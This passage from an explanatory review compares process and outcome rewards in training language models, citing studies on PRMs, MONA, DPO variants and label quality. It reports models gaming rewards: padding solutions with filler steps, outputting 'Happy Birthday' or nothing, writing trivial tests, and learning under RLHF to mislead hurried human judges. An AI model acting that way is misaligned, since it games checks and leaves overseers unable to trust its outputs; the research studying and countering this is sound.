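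The assumption about sums matters more for reversals because it rules them out. If the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, adding them up always ranks two responses in the same order as the outcome does. The assumption fails when the step rewards measure sound reasoning and the outcome comes from an answer checker. For example, the solution about Tyrion's masks gets full marks despite a nonsensical step. The theorem therefore shows that a model can learn from outcomes to achieve good outcomes, but not that it can learn from them to reason soundly.

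Jia and colleagues also proved that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best behavior as the original outcome reward, while rewarding it by its value can lead to worse behavior. Suppose two solutions both start with a 50% chance of success. The first goes to 90% and then 60%, and the second goes to 40% and then 100%. Adding the values, which are the chances after each step, favors the first solution, 1.5 to 1.4. Adding the advantages, which are the changes at each step, gives the total change in the chance of success, so it favors the second, 0.5 to 0.1.

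The theorem covers only fixed data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that gathers new data as it learns. They found an efficient method that uses only outcomes, under similar assumptions about coverage and the candidate functions. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with *d*, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step rewards, it grows only with *d*². The problem is artificial, but it shows that learning from outcomes alone can be far less efficient than learning from step rewards.

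### When flawed reasoning pays

The simple model from Ye and colleagues, in which valid reasoning always succeeds, also shows how an outcome reward can rise without any improvement in reasoning. With α and ε as before,

$$\text{expected reward} = \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\alpha + \varepsilon$$

The term (1 − α)ε is the reward from spurious successes. Its importance depends on how easily flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. An ε of 0.02 might describe a problem whose answer is a large, hard-to-guess number, and an ε of 0.5 a true-or-false question. The table assumes that 30% of attempts are valid.

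| | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.314 | 0.65 |
| Share of reward from flawed reasoning | 4.5% | 53.8% |
| Gain from raising α by 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.05 |
| Gain from raising ε by 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If ε never changed, spurious successes would slow learning without changing its goal, since more valid reasoning would still increase the reward. But a model can also raise ε by getting better at reaching right answers through flawed reasoning. The formula implies that when α is less than ε, a small increase in ε raises the reward more than an equal increase in α. Outcome rewards are therefore riskiest when the model rarely reasons validly and can easily reach the answer without doing so.

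Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These would not balance even if all four were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result are unsupported. It still gives the correct answer, 2. Only a few small numbers are plausible answers to such a question, so ε is probably high.

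### Early evidence from math word problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process training of a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Some versions started with only five worked examples in the prompt, and others first learned to imitate human-written solutions. In *final-answer RL*, the model sampled 96 solutions per problem and trained on ones with the right answer. Other versions learned to produce solutions or steps that a reward model scored highly. The reward model was either an *outcome model*, trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, or a PRM, trained on human labels for individual steps.

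At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. *Trace error* is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain a wrong step.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
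| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompt examples, then final-answer RL | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final-answer RL | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt examples, then RL on outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then RL on outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
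| Human solutions, then RL on PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Prompting alone had a final-answer error of 41.5% with a majority vote and 27.8% with an outcome model. The team did not measure trace error in either case.

With majority voting, the model that learned only from final answers got almost as many answers right as the one that imitated human solutions, but 19.8% of its correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the other model. These estimates are rough. The first ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to flag an error to 31.7% if only one did, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%.

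Outcome labels worked much better when used to train a reward model first. Among the versions that started from prompt examples and used an outcome model for selection, replacing the answer checker with the outcome model during training cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The outcome model seems to have learned to judge steps, since its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers.

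### Process, outcome and mixed rewards in a small model

In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward again, also on GSM8K but with GRPO and a much smaller model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. The outcome reward came from an answer checker. Mixed rewards combined them as

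$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The study measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and reasoning quality on 45 of them. A valid trace has no contradictions, invalid steps or unsupported jumps. The length gap is the difference between the number of steps in the trace and the number in the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Length gap | Steps matching the reference |
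|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
| 10% process | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| 50% process | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| 90% process | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |

Process rewards produced the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning. The model trained only on process rewards tended to write long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards made traces more valid and closer to the right length. The reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome gave nearly the same accuracy as process rewards alone and the best reasoning of any trained version.

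Process rewards may have led to higher accuracy because outcome rewards give a weak model little information. Palandye and colleagues sampled only five solutions per problem. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time, and an outcome reward then gives it nothing to learn from. A process reward can still score a nearly correct attempt above a hopeless one. In early experiments, DeepSeek likewise found that outcome rewards produced no meaningful gains on AIME in its smaller models, though they worked in larger ones. The process reward also partly measured the outcome, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer.

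Each reward was tested in only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance, including the surprisingly low accuracy with 10% process reward. The difference in valid traces between outcome-only and process-only training is 8 of 45 problems. The study is stronger evidence that sparse outcome rewards can hold back a very small model than that process rewards are better in general.

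### When the judge is a person in a hurry

If a person judges the whole response, ε becomes the chance that they approve a wrong one. The model can raise ε by making wrong answers more convincing, which wouldn't work on an answer checker.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages, or solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The developers had not asked the models to mislead anyone. Averaging judgments would not prevent this, because convincing errors consistently won approval.

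The study's time limits rushed people's judgments, and with more time or better tools they might have caught more of the errors. But a similar problem appeared later in training with automated judges. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, for general requests that an answer checker can't grade. DeepSeek had another of its models judge each pair four times, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. Even so, it found that training for longer on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

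DeepSeek also varied how much of a response the whole-output judgment covered. It based the helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the model's reasoning. It based the safety reward on both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning even when the summary is harmless.

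## What happens when the part-level judgments decide?

Part-level judgments can decide which of several finished responses to use, or supply the reward that trains a model. They have a good record at choosing responses, but are riskier as training rewards because the model can learn to write whatever earns high part scores.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known evidence for judging parts comes from Lightman and colleagues. They had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their process reward model (PRM) scored each step, and they selected the solution with the highest product of step scores. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome model, which predicted whether the final answer was right, did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions per problem.

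The result held on 234 problems from recent US exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. With 100 solutions sampled for each problem, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These two reward models learned from different data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller ones. The large PRM replaced the human labelers, and every small model learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

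- **Step labels**: the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error.
- **Whole-solution labels**: a single verdict, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Answer checks**: a single verdict based on the final answer.

Step labels produced the best reward models and answer checks the worst. Whole-solution labels beat answer checks because the large PRM rejects many solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Step labels did better still, and they add only the location of the error. Lightman and colleagues think this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake and a model learns little from having one more marked wrong.

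The PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Two of the six balls in Bob's bag are then the color Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted a solution that counted only one of them and got 1/6.

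A few such errors do limited harm when the PRM only chooses among sampled solutions, since a misleading solution has to turn up by chance. Lightman and colleagues did not use their PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Rewarding one sentence at a time

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did train on part-level rewards. In one experiment they taught GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. Perspective, an automated tool, scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. If *t*ⱼ is the toxicity of the first *j* sentences, the reward for sentence *j* was

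$$r_j = t_{j-1} - t_j$$

A sentence that raises the toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6 gets a reward of −0.5. The rewards for all the sentences add up to *t*₀ − *t*ₙ, which depends only on the toxicity of the complete text. The part-level and whole-output judgments therefore cannot disagree here, and any advantage of rewarding each sentence has to come from better credit assignment.

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more than one reward for the complete text. For each prompt, the team recorded the most toxic of four responses. Its toxicity averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the complete text, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks of the tool, but this caveat applies to both methods.

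Their other experiment compared part-level judgments with overall preferences. Crowdworkers read answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive clauses, sentences with factual errors, and missing information. The same workers also gave overall preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers trained three reward models on the marks and a single reward model on the preferences. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

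Annotators then compared answers from the two trained models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on part-level rewards on 61 questions (30.5%) and the model trained on overall preferences on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the other 45%. That difference could easily be chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with 39 wins to 19, and the model trained on part-level rewards also made fewer errors of the other two kinds.

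Part of the difference may be due to the weakness of the reward model trained on overall preferences, which picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer in 70.9%. With only 2,800 training examples, completeness was probably easier to learn than overall preference because it is a narrower question.

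Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn. The scores below come from the reward models themselves.

| Training | Average length | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three reward models | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Without factual accuracy | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
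| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source passages into its answers. Without the accuracy reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Part-level rewards therefore need criteria that cover everything important. One of the criteria used here, completeness, was a whole-output judgment.

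### Approving steps as a safety measure

Another reason some researchers favor judging steps is that it may be safer. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the AI research organization Ought, points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They had no record of similar telescopes to rely on. The essay argues for training AI in the same way, by rewarding steps that people understand and endorse.

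It gives two reasons. For some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, the results arrive too late to train on. And when a capable system is rewarded for results, it may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. If it is rewarded only for approved steps, it gains nothing by reaching the result another way.

Ought concedes that training on results can almost always improve any single measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on results now perform much better than the more structured systems they replaced.

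Approving each step does not remove the incentive to cheat if the training algorithm also gives a step credit for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, deal with this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *i* gets credit for its own reward and every later one. Under MONA, it gets only its own reward and an approval score:

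$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because training optimizes only one step ahead while the overseer can consider later steps.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the task, and the code earned a reward for passing them. The numbers below are invented to show the incentive.

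| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing these tests, ordinary | Credit for writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and demanding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback and earned lower rewards, but its code did better on the good tests. This pattern held across ten training runs of each kind. The setup is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

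MONA's lower reward was harmless here because the reward was flawed, but when the reward is accurate, a lower reward means worse results. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach such a move. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first response.

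MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The Gemini model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of this approach, argues that a system trained on approval learns to make its steps look good. Its explanations may gradually turn into manipulation wherever the overseer can't check them.

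According to the critique, the loss in performance would also become very large for advanced systems. Late in a long project, the best next step may depend on everything the system has learned so far. The overseer might have to redo most of the project to see why that step is good.

Lightman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion because their step labels improved performance. But someone checking a line of algebra needs only the problem and the lines above it. How well part-level judgments work probably depends on how often a judge can evaluate a step without repeating the work behind it.

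### When extra steps earn extra reward

The safety argument assumes that the judge approves only good steps. In practice, the judge is usually a process reward model (PRM). Liu and colleagues agree with DeepSeek in their survey that PRMs help more with selection and search than with reinforcement learning.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show how the hacking happens. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of a PRM's step scores, each between 0 and 1. Six easy steps that score 0.9 each add up to 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer.

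The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and kept adding steps until they were single words and emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13, which raised the total.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. If *s*ₖ is the PRM's score for step *k* of *K*, *clipping* replaces it with

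$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Here η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so padding no longer pays. The other remedy, *Delta*, rewards the difference between neighboring scores:

$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1} \;\; (k < K-1), \qquad r_{K-1} = s_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0$$

The rewards from step *k* onward then add up to *s*ₖ, so a step's credit from the PRM is its own score, no matter how many steps follow. Delta resembles MONA in this respect, although the reward for a correct answer still counts toward every step's credit.

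Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the model inserts five filler steps, each scoring 0.95, before the last step.

| Rule | Original total | Total with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 7.35 |
| Clipping, with η = 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse in training.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
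| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers, clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, before performance got worse. Using both remedies beat rewarding correct answers alone by less than a percentage point. The combination also improved five other models on almost every measure, but its main benefit was to keep the PRM from hurting performance.

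More familiar remedies were less reliable. Even with a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length, repetitive solutions could receive a higher total than correct ones. Normalizing the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the problem, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

### When stopping early earns more

Summing step scores can also encourage a model to stop too soon. *Stop Summation*, the paper that proposes training on the minimum score, gives an example from its training runs. A model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of a solution that went wrong. The PRM gave high scores to the planning and negative scores to most of the solution. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, so the negative scores in the solution also reduced the credit for the planning.

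| | Three planning steps | Six solution steps |
|---|---|---|
| Credit with the sum | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 |
| Credit with the minimum | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.32, −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning more likely and the solution less likely, so the model learns to plan and never solve anything. With the minimum, training makes every step of the failed solution less likely and lowers the probability of the step with the first error the most.

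To get this effect, the method, called PURE, reweights the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

The lower a step's score, the larger its weight. As the constant *T* approaches zero, only the worst step counts. That step and the ones before it then get the lowest score as their credit, and later steps get nothing. The example uses *T* = 1, so its values are not all equal to the lowest score.

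In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training on the minimum raised the score to 49.3 without checking any answers, compared with 48.3 for a version rewarded only for correct answers. Training with the PRM also took about 30% as many steps as that version to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

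These scores come from the best version saved during training, so they don't reflect what happened later. At around step 270, the PRM's rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores can't account for the missing solution, and these outputs contain no mathematical errors. Using the minimum also creates some incentive to stop early, since another step can lower it but never raise it.

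Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed in this way. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems helped because an empty response can't pass them.

A small change elsewhere in the algorithm produced a different hack. When the researchers subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step, responses with more steps lost more reward. The model then put its entire solution into one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the average per token instead.

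Other researchers have had less success with rewards for steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of dividing a response into steps and several ways of scoring them, including a model judge and rules that matched intermediate values. None of them helped across three model sizes and two datasets. The rewards that looked plausible suited only one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, and did not carry over to logical inference.

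A more recent paper, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), keeps the step-level feedback but drops the learned judge. It argues that PRMs bring back the opportunities for gaming that answer checkers had removed. Instead, a program checks each step against a declared type. A step that should return a date, for example, fails if it returns a paragraph. This check is hard to game, but it doesn't verify that the date is right.

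Removing the learned judge may not be enough either, because the model that Palandye and colleagues trained using only a simple matching rule also learned to write long, repetitive solutions.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM's behavior also depends on how its training data was labeled. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use *Monte Carlo labels*, which are based on how often a model reaches the right answer when it finishes the solution from a given step. Zhang and colleagues, from the team behind the Qwen models, ran eight attempts from each step and labeled the step correct if at least one succeeded.

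These labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model recovers from it one time in ten. At least one of eight attempts will then succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), giving the faulty step a positive label. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds from there only one time in ten. All eight attempts will fail 43% of the time, giving the correct step a negative label.

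Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a model that judged each step directly, and on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They tested each PRM in two ways. In the selection test, the PRM picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was the share of picks with the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. In the error-finding test, ProcessBench, its score was 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and *b* is the share of flawless solutions it accepts.

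| Step labels | Training solutions | Selection | Error finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, an older public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the team's own data, Monte Carlo labels produced the best PRM for selection, but human labels produced a much better one for finding errors. The PRMs differed little in selection, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four. Their scores for finding errors differed widely, particularly on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels scored 50.7 and the better Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.4, even though the human labels covered only MATH problems. The Monte Carlo PRM did better only on the grade-school problems.

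Only the model judge and the team's Monte Carlo labels covered the same solutions, so those two rows give the cleanest comparison. The human labels covered solutions from a different model, which may explain some of their effect.

The two tests measure different things. If a solution reaches the right answer through a flawed step, a PRM that detects the flaw gives the solution a low score and may select a wrong answer instead, while a PRM that misses the flaw gets credit for a correct selection. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a PRM trained on human labels found the flawed step 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the older Monte Carlo dataset. Yet their selection scores were almost the same, at 64.9 and 64.3.

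### Why step scores drift toward the answer

A PRM can therefore do well at selection by judging little more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues identified the lowest-scoring step in each solution, since that step has the most influence when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum. For four publicly available PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs worked largely as outcome models.

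Monte Carlo labels probably encourage this. The last step's label depends only on whether the answer is right, because there is nothing left to complete. Labels for earlier steps are noisier because they also depend on whether the model happens to recover or fail later, and the PRM will learn most from the least noisy labels. Developers add to the drift when they choose between versions of a PRM by selection score, because that score counts only final answers.

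Models with similar selection scores can differ widely at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 69.3 on selection, and an outcome model of the same size scored 68.9. On error finding, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9.

Monte Carlo labels also weaken the safety argument for judging steps, because they depend on results. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality. But when the researchers computed the approval score by having a frozen model finish the task and checking its decision, much as Monte Carlo labeling does, the tone of the rewritten applications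 began to indicate nationality.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues used *consensus filtering* to get better labels without more human work. They kept only the roughly 40% of solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on the first error. The PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the model judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, but selection scores hardly changed.

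Throwing away 60% of the data can be harmless if most of it was mislabeled. Suppose each method locates the error correctly 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and when both are wrong, their labels match one time in ten. They will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² × 0.1 = 37.6% of solutions, and 96% of the labels they agree on will be right. If both methods tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit is smaller.

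The filter also drops solutions where a step is wrong but the model usually recovers from it, so a PRM trained on the filtered data may see few examples of correct answers reached through flawed steps. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered dataset, still found the flawed step in 53.9% of such solutions, more than the PRM trained on human labels. It had apparently learned to recognize errors from solutions where they led to failure. It also beat the majority vote at selecting responses, scoring 67.6.

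Zhang and colleagues did not train a model against this PRM, so their results don't show whether it would resist reward hacking. Accurate labels alone are unlikely to prevent reward hacking. The PRM in *Stop Summation* was trained on human step labels and found errors slightly better than the PRM Zhang and colleagues trained on those labels, but it still gave high scores to "Happy Birthday".

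## How can preference training credit the good parts of a rejected response?

Part-level judgments can also guide training on preference pairs. The responses in a pair are fixed, so the model can't pad them to collect extra reward the way it did with process reward models. But ordinary DPO uses only the label on each complete response, so it penalizes everything in the rejected one.

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. One builds pairs of responses that differ in only one place. The other keeps full responses and changes how much each part counts, or whether training makes that part more or less likely.

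### Why DPO penalizes true sentences

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. A logarithm turns this product into a sum. For a sentence *s*ᵢ, let

$$\ell(s_i) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1})}$$

This measures how much more likely the sentence is under the model in training than under the reference model. Gu and colleagues use it to expand the DPO loss into a sum over sentences:

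$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_i \ell(s_i^w) - \beta \sum_j \ell(s_j^l)\Big)$$

Training pushes up every sentence in the preferred response and pushes down every sentence in the rejected one, whether or not the sentence is true. For example, response A might answer the question but have one false sentence out of five, while response B has five true sentences and no answer. If a person prefers A, the first update pushes up each of A's sentences, including the false one, with a strength of β/2, and pushes down each of B's true sentences with the same strength.

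An upward push doesn't guarantee that a sentence becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums, so it can fall while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. When Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on pairs of summaries in *TIS-DPO*, both the preferred and the rejected summaries became less likely.

If both responses begin with the same sentences, those sentences contribute identical terms to the two sums in the expansion, so those terms cancel.

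### Pairs that share a beginning

Step-DPO, a 2024 method for math problems, relies on this cancellation. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, describe how it works. Someone finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and adds a correct alternative for the wrong step. The loss compares only the two versions of that step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell(s_k^{+}) - \beta\, \ell(s_k^{-})\big)$$

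In the problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, two solutions might both begin with *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. One correctly continues with 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and the other continues with 5*x* = 6*x* − 7. Step-DPO makes the first continuation more likely and the second less likely, without penalizing the wrong solution's opening line.

Finding the first error usually requires a person or a strong model such as GPT-4. Xu, Mao and colleagues also object that Step-DPO ignores all the other steps.

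Because both sides of a Step-DPO pair share a beginning, the model learns nothing about that beginning. If a solution starts with a valid approach that leads nowhere, Step-DPO corrects only the first false step, which may come much later. The model also learns nothing about how to finish the solution. And Step-DPO can't build a pair from a response without a wrong step. Response B contains nothing false, so a method that looks for the first false sentence can't use it to teach the model to answer the question.

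In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to the end of the solution. They use repeated completions, as in Monte Carlo labeling, to estimate how much each step changes the chance of a right answer. They then choose the step with the largest gain and generate two new continuations from it, one that succeeds and one that fails. In one example, the question is what the date will be in 24 hours if it was September 1, 2021 a week ago. The model misread the question, and in the simulations only a continuation from its second step could still reach the right answer.

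These pairs can teach a model to finish a solution. However, DPO still gives the same credit to everything in each continuation, so it also makes the sound steps in the failed one less likely. Branching reduces the amount of text that gets the wrong credit but doesn't eliminate the problem.

### Step pairs in 2026

In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) use a model with two parts. A planner writes a short description of the next step, including its goal, and the base model then writes the step. Some preference pairs compare approaches, using two plans for the next step, and others compare two ways of carrying out the same plan.

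The method picks the winner by the estimated chance *g* of eventually reaching the right answer, so a valid step that leads nowhere can lose. It keeps a pair only if

$$\log g(\text{after the better step}) - \log g(\text{after the worse step}) > 0.4$$

This requires the better step's chance of success to be at least 1.49 times the other's. A pair of steps with chances of 30% and 20% qualifies, but a pair with 90% and 80% does not. Both steps follow the same text, so ranking them by chance of success gives the same order as ranking them by advantage.

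Each estimate uses eight attempts to finish the solution. If the estimate were just the share of attempts that succeeded, two equally good steps with a 30% chance of success would seem different enough to form a pair about 70% of the time. The method weights the attempts using a learned predictor of success, which should reduce this noise. It also collects new pairs from the current model in each round of training.

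Xiong and colleagues report that their method does better on math, science and logic problems than training on examples alone or reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. These results reflect the combined effect of the planner and the step pairs.

### Editing the rejected response

Another way to build a pair is to repair the rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used the language model Claude 2 to do this with as few edits as possible. One response listed oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. Claude 2 replaced iron with aluminum and rewrote the sentence about iron, but left the correct material about oxygen and silicon unchanged.

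The team used these pairs to train a reward model that scores each token and averages the scores. If the original and edited responses have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, those tokens cancel and only the edited text affects the loss. If the lengths differ, the unchanged tokens don't cancel completely because their scores are divided by different token counts.

The cancellation would also be incomplete in DPO, so the good parts of the rejected response would be mostly but not entirely protected. Everything before the first edit cancels exactly, but unchanged sentences after it follow different text in the two versions, so their probabilities can differ.

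Xu, Qiu and colleagues used their reward model for reinforcement learning and compared the resulting responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Ordinary training had a win rate of 46.5% against that model. Edited pairs with one reward per response raised it to 51.2%, and adding token rewards raised it only to 51.6%, so nearly all the gain came from the pairs. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the figure for ordinary training came from an earlier paper. Claude judged the responses, and it may favor the kind of edits it makes itself.

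People can choose what to edit instead. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long responses and gave reasons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing a chain of versions, each with one more repair than the last.

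The team trained models on different pairs from these chains and had people compare them. They used the comparisons to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Preferred and rejected responses | Pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 1383 |
| Two sampled responses, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
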